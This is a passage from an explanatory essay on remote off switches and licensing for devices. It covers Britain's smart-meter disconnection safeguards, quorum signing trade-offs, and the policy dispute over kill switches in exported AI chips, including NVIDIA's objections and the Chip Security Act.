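The reduced mode is better because it works reasonably well whatever the odds of an outbreak. For the first ten days of silence, printing only old sequences costs at most about $1,000 a day more than the best choice, whether the chance is one in 1,000 or one in 10 million. Halting could waste almost $2,000 a day, and running normally could cause $100,000 of expected harm on the tenth day alone. An engineer who can remove the catastrophic action without stopping the machine therefore needs only a rough estimate of the odds.

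Stopping devices can also be catastrophic. If one hospital's chips fail, other hospitals can take some of its patients, but they can't if every hospital loses its chips at once. The loss per device therefore rises with the number that stop together, and the rule for a single device doesn't account for this. The worst time to halt all synthesizers might be a pandemic, when laboratories need them to develop tests and vaccines. An attacker who wanted to make a pandemic worse would have a reason to silence the authority then.

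Reduced modes are hardest to design when harmless and dangerous work look alike. A large AI data center might use the same chips, connected in the same way, to train a medical model and a model that can design weapons. If the authority can't tell the two apart, limiting operation during an outage to a few days is defensible despite the burden on honest owners. The authority would then need to be able to repair the outage or bring in a backup signer within that time in almost every case.

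## Limiting the power to disable

In 2010, Britain was planning to replace its 47 million gas and electricity meters with smart meters that energy companies could turn off remotely. Ross Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria, security researchers at Cambridge University, warned that an enemy might use these switches to cut off the country's electricity. Their summary on Light Blue Touchpaper, *Who controls the off switch?*, said that removing this risk could be more complicated than it looked. Britain went ahead with the switches but added safeguards against mass disconnection.

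### An off switch in every meter

The companies wanted the switch for customers who didn't pay their bills. Before smart meters, a company had to get a court order and send a team to install a prepayment meter, which supplies only what the customer has already paid for. With a smart meter, it could move a customer to prepayment from its office. The old procedure was expensive, but it also limited abuse, because each case needed its own court order and nobody could have sent teams to a million homes in one night.

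The Register's *Smart meters pose hacker kill-switch risk, warn boffins* (2010) quotes the paper's list of possible attackers: a hostile government agency, a terrorist organization or "even a militant environmental group". Before smart meters, an attacker who wanted to cut off a country's electricity had to damage power stations or transmission lines, which were increasingly well defended.

*Smart meter security*, a 2011 survey by Anderson and Fuloria, explained that an attacker might not need the keys that sign commands. An attacker could instead get in through the systems for updating software, setting tariffs and sending bills, or through the transfer of keys when a customer changed supplier. Some meters accepted as many as 200 instructions, which might interact in ways that an attacker could exploit. A faulty update could also cause a mass disconnection without any attacker.

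Recovery would be slow. Anderson and Fuloria expected the government to let any competent electrician bypass dead meters while contractors spent a year or more visiting every house. Britain had about 26 million homes, so visiting them all in a year would take more than 10,000 technicians, each visiting ten homes a day for 250 days.

The researchers proposed two main safeguards before a national rollout: a local override, so that people could restore their own supply, and shared control, so that no single organization could turn meters off. In *Data Privacy and Security for Smart Meters*, a response to the government's consultation, Anderson, Fuloria and Leverett also asked officials to publish the list of attacks that the system had to withstand. The government kept its centralized network despite their warning that it would be much more vulnerable than a distributed one.

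### The safeguards Britain built

A licensed monopoly, the Data Communications Company (DCC), carries messages between energy companies and meters. The system's strictest checks apply to "critical" commands, which include cutting off a home's supply. Such a command goes through several steps:

1. The supplier asks the DCC for the command. The DCC sends the command back for a final check, according to the independent website Smart Me, and the supplier signs it.
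2. The DCC holds the command back if the supplier has sent too many of that kind.
3. The DCC checks any company certificates in the command against a revocation list. If they pass, it adds an authentication code, a short number that it can calculate only with a secret key.
4. The meter checks the supplier's signature, the DCC's code and whether a sender of that type may give such an order.

Smart Energy Code Company's *MP129 ‘Allowing the use of CNSA variant for ECDSA’* contains the technical rules for the signature and the code. These rules implement shared control, so a thief with a supplier's signing key still needs the DCC's code, and a corrupt DCC employee still needs the supplier's signature. The rules also limit what each key can do. The companies that run the local cables can sign only one kind of critical command, which updates security keys, so a thief with one of their keys couldn't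 directly disconnect homes.

The cap on commands is the main protection against someone who has taken over a supplier's systems. Under Smart Energy Code Company's *Threshold Anomaly Detection Procedures*, each supplier sets its own cap for each kind of command, based on how many it expects to send in a given period. If it sets no cap for a critical command, the cap is zero. The DCC also sets caps.

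The DCC quarantines any commands above the cap and alerts the supplier, which has 120 hours to investigate. To release any of them, the supplier must send a file marking each command "Release" or "Delete", signed with a key that it uses only for such files. A supplier that wants a higher cap normally waits up to 72 hours, or 24 in an urgent case. If the new figure looks out of line with official guidance, the DCC telephones a senior officer at the supplier, who can insist on it.

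If a supplier had a cap of 500 disconnections a day, an attacker who controlled its systems but couldn't raise the cap would need 2,000 days to cut off a million homes. The cap wouldn't protect the first 500 households, though, and these checks don't test whether a particular customer should lose power, so a supplier could pass all of them and still disconnect the wrong house.

A cap on commands also can't stop a meter that turns itself off. Hunn, a critic quoted in ITPro's *Government's smart meter project could be a security risk*, warned that a rogue programmer could hide code in the meters that would shut them all off on a chosen date. The locks in the Newag trains worked without a remote command too.

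Britain uses certification to guard against bad meters. Independent laboratories test each model against security standards, and suppliers can communicate only with certified equipment, according to Smart Energy Code Company. South Africa's experience shows why testing before installation matters. Customers in Soweto discovered that their prepayment meters gave them maximum credit whenever the voltage dropped to between 160 and 180 volts, a condition that the designers in Britain hadn't tested. People began throwing chains over power lines to cause the drop, and the utility had to replace 55,000 meters, according to Anderson and Fuloria.

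Most of the public evidence on how Britain's system has performed concerns the rollout. The parliamentary Energy Security and Net Zero Committee's *Smart Meters* (June 2025) listed delays, rising costs, faulty devices and billing problems. These are poor measures of whether the safeguards would stop a mass disconnection. Even years without one would be weak evidence that the safeguards work, since a hostile state would probably save such an attack for a war. Techdirt's *UK Government Says Smart Meters Can Definitely Be Trusted* quotes a statement from GCHQ, the intelligence agency that helped design the security, conceding that "no system is completely secure".

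The industry's security committee rehearses a major attack every year, and one rehearsal exposed a problem with the caps. After an attack, suppliers would need to send far more commands than usual to repair the damage, and the DCC would quarantine any commands above the caps unless each supplier had first raised its own caps.

Smart Energy Code Company's *MP265 ‘Implementing ADT changes in response to a Security Incident’* (2024) proposed letting the DCC temporarily raise every supplier's caps, with the committee's approval. Design and first tests would cost an estimated £200,000 to £300,000. The proposal would speed up recovery, but it would also create a way to lift the protection from the whole country at once. An attacker might stage a small incident to get officials to raise the caps before a larger one.

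### What a quorum does to each risk

Britain's shared control needs both parties. In a larger group, n people or organizations can each hold a key, and a signature is valid only if at least k of them take part. The effect of this k-of-n quorum depends on whether the signature stops devices or keeps them running.

If devices stop only on a signed command, raising k, the number of signatures required, makes a wrongful stop harder, and the devices keep running when signers are unavailable. British meters likewise keep running without a command, so a failure at the DCC prevents suppliers from disconnecting anyone remotely but does not interrupt the electricity supply.

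If devices need a license signed by k of n signers, raising k makes it harder for a thief to license a condemned device but easier to halt the fleet. Any n − k + 1 signers can block a license by refusing, since only k − 1 others remain. Petrie suggests protecting chip licenses from key theft by requiring signatures from several regulators, perhaps two-thirds of an approved group. With nine regulators, six would have to sign, and any four could stop every chip by refusing.

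The table assumes that each signer is available 99% of the time and that their failures are independent.

| Quorum | Keys a thief needs | Refusals that block a license | Share of time with too few signers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 1 | 1% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 4.9% |
| 6 of 9 | 6 | 4 | About 1 in 800,000 |

If all five signers are required, they are all available 95.1% of the time (0.99⁵), so the authority can't sign for about 18 days a year in total. If any three of the five are enough, signing is blocked only when at least three are unavailable at once, which happens for about five minutes a year.

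The second and third columns always add up to n + 1, since k + (n − k + 1) = n + 1. With a fixed number of signers, increasing protection against theft therefore reduces protection against refusal by the same amount. Improving both requires adding signers. An authority that wants either kind of attack to require at least five people needs nine signers and a 5-of-9 quorum.

Real signers are unlikely to fail independently. If all five use the same cloud service and it is down for one hour in 1,000, a 3-of-5 quorum will be unable to sign for at least one hour in 1,000, about a hundred times the rate calculated in the table. The actual rate would be closer to the calculated one if the signers were in different countries and used different software and network connections.

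If a fleet's seven-day licenses are renewed daily, the fleet can keep running through a signer's short accidental absence. Even a 5-of-5 fleet, which needs every signer, would survive one being away for a weekend. But if one of the signers is a government that wants to stop the fleet, it can refuse to sign, and the licenses will all expire within a week.

A minority that refuses to sign licenses can also choose whose chips to disable. Under the 6-of-9 rule, four governments could withhold licenses from one rival's chips and sign for everyone else's, even if the other five objected. If the same nine governments used stop commands instead, six would have to agree to disable the rival's chips.

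A lower quorum makes sense where stopping devices is the greater danger. For hospital chips, the authority might require 3 of 9 signers. Seven signers would then have to refuse before the chips stopped, but the authority would have to accept that three stolen keys could license a condemned chip. For DNA synthesizers, it might prefer 6 of 9.

A quorum doesn't guarantee that several people have considered each decision. A large chip fleet would need 23,000 signatures a second, as worked out earlier, so every signer would need a computer to sign automatically. People could vote only on which devices to refuse, and an attacker who broke into enough of the signing computers could ignore the vote.

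### Smaller batches and slower orders

Petrie also suggests using different license keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft affects only part of the fleet. If an authority divides a million chips into 20 equal batches, a stolen key can license at most 50,000 chips, and destroying a key can stop no more than that.

The drawback is that the authority has 20 keys to guard. If each has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year, the chance of losing at least one rises from 1% to 18%. The average number of chips affected stays at 10,000 a year. Separate batches therefore make outages more frequent but smaller, which is an improvement if other chips can take over the work. A hospital should have chips from several batches, or the theft of one key could still stop all its chips.

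This only works if the keys are stored in different places and controlled by different people. A thief who breaks into a building that holds all 20 gets the keys to the whole fleet, and an official who controls all 20 can refuse every batch.

**Rate caps** work well for stop commands. A proof-gated fleet could have an intermediary like the DCC that passed on no more than 100 stop orders a day. This would limit the damage from a stolen key, a malicious employee like the one who disabled cars in Austin, or a faulty database that marked half the fleet for disablement. But if researchers found a bug in the proof checker and every device had to stop, stopping a million devices at 100 a day would take 27 years. The authority would need an exception to the cap, which could require a larger quorum than ordinary orders.

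A cap can't protect a licensed fleet in the same way, because an intermediary that can hold back a stop order still can't create a license when the issuer refuses one. Someone else would need to have valid licenses ready.

### Notice and appeal

An authority could announce each stop some days before it takes effect, giving the owner time to point out a mistake. Each day of notice prevents a day of lost work if the order is wrong, but allows another day of danger if it is right. Notice is worthwhile when the ratio of wrong orders to right ones exceeds H/C, where H is the daily harm from leaving a noncompliant device running and C is the daily loss from stopping a compliant one.

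With the illustrative figures from the last section, that ratio is 5,000 to 1 for a synthesizer and 20 to 1 for a hospital chip. No authority should be wrong that often, so notice is hard to justify when the authority suspects dangerous use. But most orders in the cases above concerned unpaid loans, missing certificates or disputed contracts. In such disputes, H can be smaller than C, and then even a modest error rate justifies a delay.

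Licenses can give owners some notice without adding delay, because a device that is refused renewal runs until its current license expires. With seven-day licenses renewed daily, an owner who immediately hears of a refusal has most of a week to object. But a dangerous owner also learns how much time is left.

Notice is of little use if the owner can appeal only to the organization that made the mistake. The DCC quarantines unusual volumes of commands, but British suppliers decide for themselves whether to release most of them, so the quarantine doesn't give households a way to contest a command.

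An independent appeals body would need a way to enforce its decisions. A court can order an authority to issue a license, but an authority that has ignored the owner might ignore the court too, or take weeks to comply. The appeals body could instead have its own key, which could be used only to issue a 14-day license for one named device. The chips would have to accept that key from the beginning, because an authority in a dispute could refuse to send the update that added it.

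The appeals body's key creates another target for thieves, and an owner with no case could appeal just to gain time. A limit on how many licenses the appeals body can issue each week would contain both problems. Secret evidence is harder to deal with. If an intelligence service says that a laboratory belongs to a terrorist group, the owner may never see the reason for the stop, so some members of the appeals body would need security clearance to examine the evidence.

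### Licenses for when the authority can't or won't sign

The stockpile of signed licenses described earlier could also protect against the authority itself, if an independent third party held it. Suppose a court in another country holds 13 seven-day licenses for every device, enough for three months. It would release them if the authority went bankrupt, stayed silent for several days or refused licenses to more than 1% of the fleet in a week. The last condition would work something like a rate cap, because the authority could still refuse individual devices but not the whole fleet at once.

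The reserve could restart devices that had already stopped, which a backup key that can only extend current licenses could not do. It would also need no signing equipment during the emergency. But the court would need an up-to-date list of condemned devices, or it would restart those as well. The 1% rule would have to allow for a real emergency, perhaps by letting a large majority of the signers suspend it. Like any stockpile, the reserve wouldn't work with Petrie's main hardware design.

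Reserves don't help a site that can't receive them. Petrie suggests using a satellite link or courier when a connection is broken, and either would also work during a flood of internet traffic or a government block on the network. Neither would help if the authority refused to sign, and a large operator would have to pay for couriers and regular practice.

Carrying messages by hand also creates a security problem for data centers that stay off the internet to protect their secrets. Petrie acknowledges that operators of these data centers may worry about sending out the 10 kilobytes of random numbers that a chip needs for its licenses, because nobody can tell a random number from a disguised secret by looking at it. A typical encryption key is only 32 bytes, so a tampered chip could hide about 300 of them in one request. Petrie's alternative design, which makes its numbers from a fixed ID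 and a counter, would largely avoid this problem because an inspector could predict what each request should contain.

### When the key is gone

An attacker might destroy the authority's private key instead of stealing it. Besides the distant backups mentioned earlier, Petrie recommends certified hardware security modules (tamper-resistant devices that store keys and sign with them) and strict control over who can enter the buildings.

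Keeping more copies makes loss less likely but theft more likely. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of being destroyed in a given year and a 0.1% chance of being stolen. With three copies that fail independently, the chance of losing all of them in the same year falls to one in a million, but the chance of a theft rises to about 0.3%. A thief can't use an encrypted copy without the decryption key, but the authority then has to protect that key from loss as well.

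The authority can also split a key into five shares, any three of which are enough to rebuild it. A single theft or fire then does little harm. As with a quorum, a thief needs three shares, and destroying three makes the key unrecoverable.

British meters instead store the public half of a separate recovery key. This key can authorize the replacement of other keys, such as a supplier's key that has been lost or stolen, but it can't sign any other kind of command. Smart Energy Code Company's specification also lets a meter without a reliable clock skip the check on expiry dates when it installs new keys, so that a wrong date can't block the replacement. As a result, such a meter might accept an expired certificate.

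A recovery key needs at least as much protection as the keys it replaces, because a thief who used it to install new keys might lock out the real supplier. Petrie's hardware blocks can't receive new keys, but their designers could build in a second public key from the start and keep the matching private key offline until the first private key was lost.

### Overrides and rehearsals

An override lets the owner restart a device on the spot. Anderson and Fuloria recommended one for home gateways, which would let appliances respond to electricity prices. Germany's information security agency wanted to make these gateways secure enough to trust, but Anderson and Fuloria preferred to let people switch off a hacked one by hand until the maker fixed it. They argued that making the gateway less critical would also make it less attractive to attackers.

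The same reasoning applies to a proof-gated device. An attack on the authority's servers achieves much less if every owner can undo its effect in a minute. A synthesizer could have a button behind a seal. Pressing the button would let the machine run for 48 hours without a license, and it would work only once until an inspector visited to reset it. The machine would still check proofs, and a remote attacker couldn't break the seals on a million machines.

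An owner whose device is being disabled for good reason could also use the override to keep it running for another 48 hours. For a data center that needs three months to train a dangerous AI system, that is only about 2% of the training time. For a synthesizer whose owner has found a flaw in the specification, it could be enough time to print a forbidden strand. The override is therefore much safer to allow for the data center than for the synthesizer, unless the data center has a job that is nearly finished.

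Owners also get rid of overrides and other emergency equipment when keeping it is too much trouble. In the United States, power plants that could start without help from the grid counted as critical and had to meet expensive security rules. According to Anderson and Fuloria, some coal plants removed their diesel generators to escape the rules, which made the grid more fragile. Owners might likewise stop installing override buttons if an authority charged for every inspection or treated owners as suspects for using the buttons.

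Each of these measures can fail the first time somebody needs it. A backup key may not work, a courier may not be allowed into a data center, or the reserve licenses may be for chips that the owner has since replaced. An authority could find such faults by withholding licenses once a year from a small part of the fleet whose owners have agreed, then restoring service using only the backups. A tabletop exercise would be cheaper and interrupt nobody. One such exercise revealed that Britain's caps could delay recovery, but it couldn't show whether 10,000 stopped machines would start again.

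## The dispute over off switches in AI chips

The United States restricts exports of its most advanced AI chips, mainly to keep them out of China. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, conceded at a Senate hearing on 3 December that people were smuggling computers with NVIDIA chips into China, though he maintained that the company had obeyed the export rules.

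Some researchers and policymakers want a way to switch off exported chips after they are sold. NVIDIA firmly opposes this. Congress may soon pass a bill on chip smuggling that neither requires off switches nor clearly forbids them.

### What supporters want from an off switch

A smuggled AI chip is valuable because it can do several years of computing. If it needed a new license every week, a buyer in a forbidden country would get about a week's work from it. The looters in Melitopol likewise had harvesters they couldn't use.

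How well this deters smuggling depends on the cost of breaking the switch. Suppose a shipment of 1,000 chips would sell for $30 million. If a laboratory can spend $10 million to find one flaw and then unlock every chip with the same file, the smuggler still profits and can unlock the next shipment at no extra cost. If each chip needs $50,000 of delicate physical work, unlocking the shipment costs $50 million and the smuggler loses money. A breakable switch can therefore still be useful if an attacker has to break each chip separately. This favors switches built into a chip's circuits over firmware checks, which a single flaw might defeat on every chip.

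Supporters also want to be able to halt dangerous AI development. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips running for weeks or months, so an authority that stopped renewing seven-day licenses could interrupt the training without the developer's cooperation.

For that purpose, the switches would have to be in far more chips. Export control needs them only in chips that leave the United States, but several leading AI companies train their models there. An authority with switches only in exported chips could stop a laboratory in Malaysia but not one in California. Older chips would also lack switches. If an owner replaces a fifth of its original chips each year, three-fifths of them will still be in use without a switch after two years.

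### NVIDIA's objections

In August 2025, NVIDIA said in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its chips had no kill switches and shouldn't have them. It argued that building them in would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and would damage trust in American technology.

How much a hacker would gain depends on the design. A thief with the signing key could use stop commands to switch chips off, but could use licenses only to keep chips running that were meant to be shut off. NVIDIA's word "gift" therefore fits stop commands better than licenses. But the company also objects to any single point of failure, and a licensing authority is one unless several independent signers can replace each other.

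NVIDIA says its chips are used in equipment including CT scanners, air-traffic radar, self-driving cars and game consoles. Putting an off switch in all of them would be reckless, but the current bill covers only chips designed or marketed for data centers. It would exclude game consoles and probably most scanners, but would cover the chips in a data center that a hospital rents to analyze its scans.

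NVIDIA cites flaws that researchers found in the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993, as a warning. The government kept copies of the chips' keys so that officials with legal authority could listen to encrypted calls. The most famous flaw, which the researcher Matt Blaze published in 1994, let users keep the encryption while defeating the government's access, but it didn't help outsiders listen in. The Clipper chip is therefore a better warning that owners will get around a control they dislike than that hackers will take it over.

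NVIDIA also compares a chip with a kill switch to a car that the dealer can still brake remotely after selling it. American lenders already use similar technology, called starter-interrupt devices. One loan company wrongly disabled cars at least 7,500 times, which supports NVIDIA's case. But most of those cases were ordinary errors, which shows that a remote switch can be in use for years without hackers causing most of the damage.

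NVIDIA accepts features such as remotely wiping a lost phone because they are optional software under the user's control. A fault wired into a chip, as in Petrie's hardware off switch, is permanent. But software can also take control away from a user. NVIDIA's virtual GPUs slow to an idle level without a license, and a firmware update could add a license check to some chips already in use. NVIDIA's statement that its chips have no kill switch therefore applies only to the chips as they are now.

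### China and the H20

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA on 31 July 2025, a few days before the company published its post, to explain alleged backdoors in the H20. NVIDIA had designed this chip for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips, and claims by American experts that the technology for tracking and remote shutdown was mature. It published no evidence that the H20 could be tracked or shut down remotely. NVIDIA denied that its chips had any backdoor, but Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20 in the following weeks.

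The dispute supports NVIDIA's warning about trust, since a mere proposal in Washington to track chips gave Beijing grounds to question one already on sale. NVIDIA also had no easy way to disprove the suspicion, because showing that billions of transistors contain no hidden function is much harder than demonstrating that a chip has a particular one.

But China also wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips, so its reaction is poor evidence of what a neutral customer would do. A customer in Brazil or India might prefer a chip with a documented off switch, known key holders and published rules to one that might have a secret switch. It might also buy a Chinese chip to avoid depending on the US government.

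### Computers that never go online

Some computers are air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to outside networks. Armed forces and intelligence agencies use them for secret work, and operators of some critical systems isolate them to protect them from hackers. One objection to chip licenses is that they would make these computers depend on outside permission, which their owners are trying to avoid.

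Supporters answer that a signed license is a small file that a courier can bring on a memory stick. If an air-gapped site has 10,000 chips and each license takes up 200 bytes, a full set is two megabytes. The site would need 52 deliveries a year with seven-day licenses, or four or five with 90-day licenses.

Petrie's firmware design suits such a site well. A chip's ID doesn't change, so the operator can send the authority a list of IDs once, and after that files only need to travel into the site. An infected memory stick can bring malware across an air gap, but the site could reduce this risk by having a separate computer confirm that each file contains a valid license and nothing else. The authority would still learn from the list of IDs how many chips a secret site had.

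Stored licenses let a site keep running without a connection, but the site still needs somebody else's permission. An allied country's defense ministry might receive every license on time for ten years and then disagree with Washington about a war. If new licenses stopped, its chips would run only until the stored ones were used up. The ministry could ask for a large stockpile or a role in signing licenses, and a government that expects to act against its allies' wishes would probably want both.

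The authority could not simply exempt air-gapped sites, because a developer hiding a dangerous AI project would also want to keep it offline. The exemption would therefore cover some of the chips that an off switch is meant to stop. Longer licenses with inspections would be a more sensible concession. Inspectors could confirm what the site was doing, and the site would have months to fix the problem if delivery of a new license failed.

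### Location checks report, licenses stop

Much of the current debate is about locating chips rather than disabling them. A location check can show that a chip may have left its permitted place but doesn't stop it from working, whereas a chip with an expired license stops working wherever it is.

The difference is greatest during an outage. If the servers for location checks failed for eight days, the authority might receive thousands of false reports and its staff would waste time investigating them, but no customer would lose any computing. The whole fleet would stop if the chips had seven-day licenses and the authority failed for eight days.

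Location checks are also weaker against smuggling. An authority that learns that 500 chips have disappeared can investigate the seller and refuse future exports to the buyer, but the chips keep working for whoever has them. Location checks also miss customers who use chips remotely, because a chip in a permitted data center passes the check whoever is using it. Mollman notes lawmakers' concern that Chinese companies might rent computing power this way. A licensing authority could stop such a chip, but only if it found out about the customer some other way.

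NVIDIA has moved toward location checks while still opposing off switches. On 30 November 2026, it announced that it was expanding its export-control program. It will require companies outside the United States that rent out AI computing power, known as "neoclouds", to use its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

The software monitors the chips' condition and helps verify their identity and location. It already covers more than 100,000 data center chips, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026), a Chinese news report. The report says the software is not a built-in GPS tracker or a remote shutdown system. It also says NVIDIA has given no starting date and hasn't explained in detail whether customers must install the software on older equipment.

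Requiring neoclouds to install the tool fits only loosely with NVIDIA's 2025 position, which supported monitoring software used with the customer's knowledge and consent. A neocloud that has to install the tool knows about it but has little choice about consenting. Software that only reports can also stop a machine by accident, as CrowdStrike's faulty file did in 2024, so NVIDIA should release updates to the tool in stages.

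The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, also called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsored the bill, said that NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him tracking was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from an interview with MIT Technology Review. Foster said that they never put this in writing, and NVIDIA didn't respond to the magazine. NVIDIA's decision to require Fleet Intelligence suggests that at least some form of location check is practical.

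Opponents of off switches still have reason to watch these tools closely. A reliable location check needs a chip with an identity that nobody can copy, firmware that the chip's owner can't replace, and a trusted server to contact. A licensing scheme needs most of the same parts. Once those parts are in place, adding the power to stop a chip becomes easier, and the decision to add it depends more on law than on engineering.

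### What the Chip Security Act says

The bill in question is the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025), which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. Representative Bill Huizenga offered a later version in June 2026 in the *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

Huizenga's text gives the Secretary of Commerce a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips. The mechanism must provide a way to verify whether somebody has illegally diverted a chip to a country of concern. Messages to a trusted server in a known place would count, as would regular audits at the customer's site or statements from a reliable company that it still has all its chips. The first requirement might therefore involve no change to the chips.

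When a mechanism can't confirm that a chip is where it should be, Commerce may require a report after allowing reasonable time for checks and repairs, but nothing in this process disables the chip.

Supporters of the bill describe one of its clauses as a prohibition on kill switches. The clause begins "Nothing in this section may be construed to direct the Secretary to", and then lists several things. One of them is to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would restrict or stop a chip outside a permitted area.)

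This wording does not require kill switches, but it also does not prohibit the Secretary from requiring them.

The difference matters because of a power the Secretary would get later. Within two years of the bill becoming law, and then annually for three more years, the Secretary must assess possible improvements to the mechanisms, including ways to prevent tampering and "any other method the Secretary determines appropriate for the prevention of unauthorized use". An off switch is such a method. If the Secretary finds an improvement appropriate, the Secretary "may" require it in chips exported from then on. The clause about kill switches covers only what the bill directs the Secretary to do, so it doesn't restrict this optional power.

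The two versions differ in several ways that bear on off switches:

| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First requirement | Location verification within 180 days | A way to detect diversion within a year, which can be an audit |
| Aims of the later assessment | Include to "prevent, hinder, and detect" unauthorized use | Include better compliance and detecting illegal diversion |
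| Changing how illicitly acquired chips work | The Secretary must study it | No mention |
| Checking what work a chip is doing | The Secretary must study it | No mention |
| Other ways to prevent unauthorized use | The Secretary must study any that seem appropriate | The same |
| If the Secretary finds a further mechanism appropriate | Must require it | May require it |
| Kill switches | No mention | The bill doesn't direct the Secretary to require them |

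The 2025 bill came closer to proposing an off switch. It called for a study of methods to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, which would naturally include slowing or disabling them. The 2026 text drops that phrase, which is the best evidence in the wording that its drafters didn't want off switches. But they kept the broader phrase about preventing unauthorized use, which can cover the same methods.

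A company that challenged an off-switch requirement could point to the missing phrase and to the clause on kill switches. It could also argue that courts are often reluctant to read a large new power into vague wording. The Secretary would also have to study how any new mechanism would affect performance and whether it would introduce new vulnerabilities. These are serious obstacles to such a requirement, but the company might struggle to get a court to hear its case, because Huizenga's text applies a section of existing export law that exempts most export-control decisions from the ordinary statute for suing federal agencies.

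Two other provisions limit what the clause can do for either side. The bill leaves the government's other export powers untouched, so Commerce could try to make an off switch a condition of an export license under existing law. The bill's mandates also cover only exports and transfers abroad, so it would do little for anyone who wants to be able to halt dangerous AI development in American data centers.

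The Secretary could waive the requirements only if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, they were inconsistent with national security, and existing export powers had failed to deal with competition from foreign chips. The Secretary would have to give Congress at least 30 days' notice with a detailed analysis. The waiver addresses the worry that customers will turn to Chinese chips, but many might already have left by the time foreign sales were large enough to justify it.

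Some critics think the bill is too weak. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger without legal training, objects that audits in the version a House committee passed in March 2026 are "periodic" rather than random. An owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move evidence beforehand. Rehman also considers the deadlines far too long. On the June timetable, if the bill becomes law this month, an improved mechanism from the first assessment could arrive as late as December 2030.

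### The bill in December 2026

Congressional leaders plan to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The act would join two other measures limiting China's access to chip technology. Beijing denounced the plan in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

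Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that Scott's approval was the last the plan needed and that leaders expected to release the defense bill within days. One accompanying measure would bar sales of NVIDIA's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

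The final text was still unpublished on 4 December, and negotiators may have changed the clause on kill switches. If the final clause reads that nothing in the bill may be construed to "permit" the Secretary to require kill switches, rather than to "direct" the Secretary to require them, the bill will give the Secretary no power to do so. Commerce could then require them only under its older export powers.
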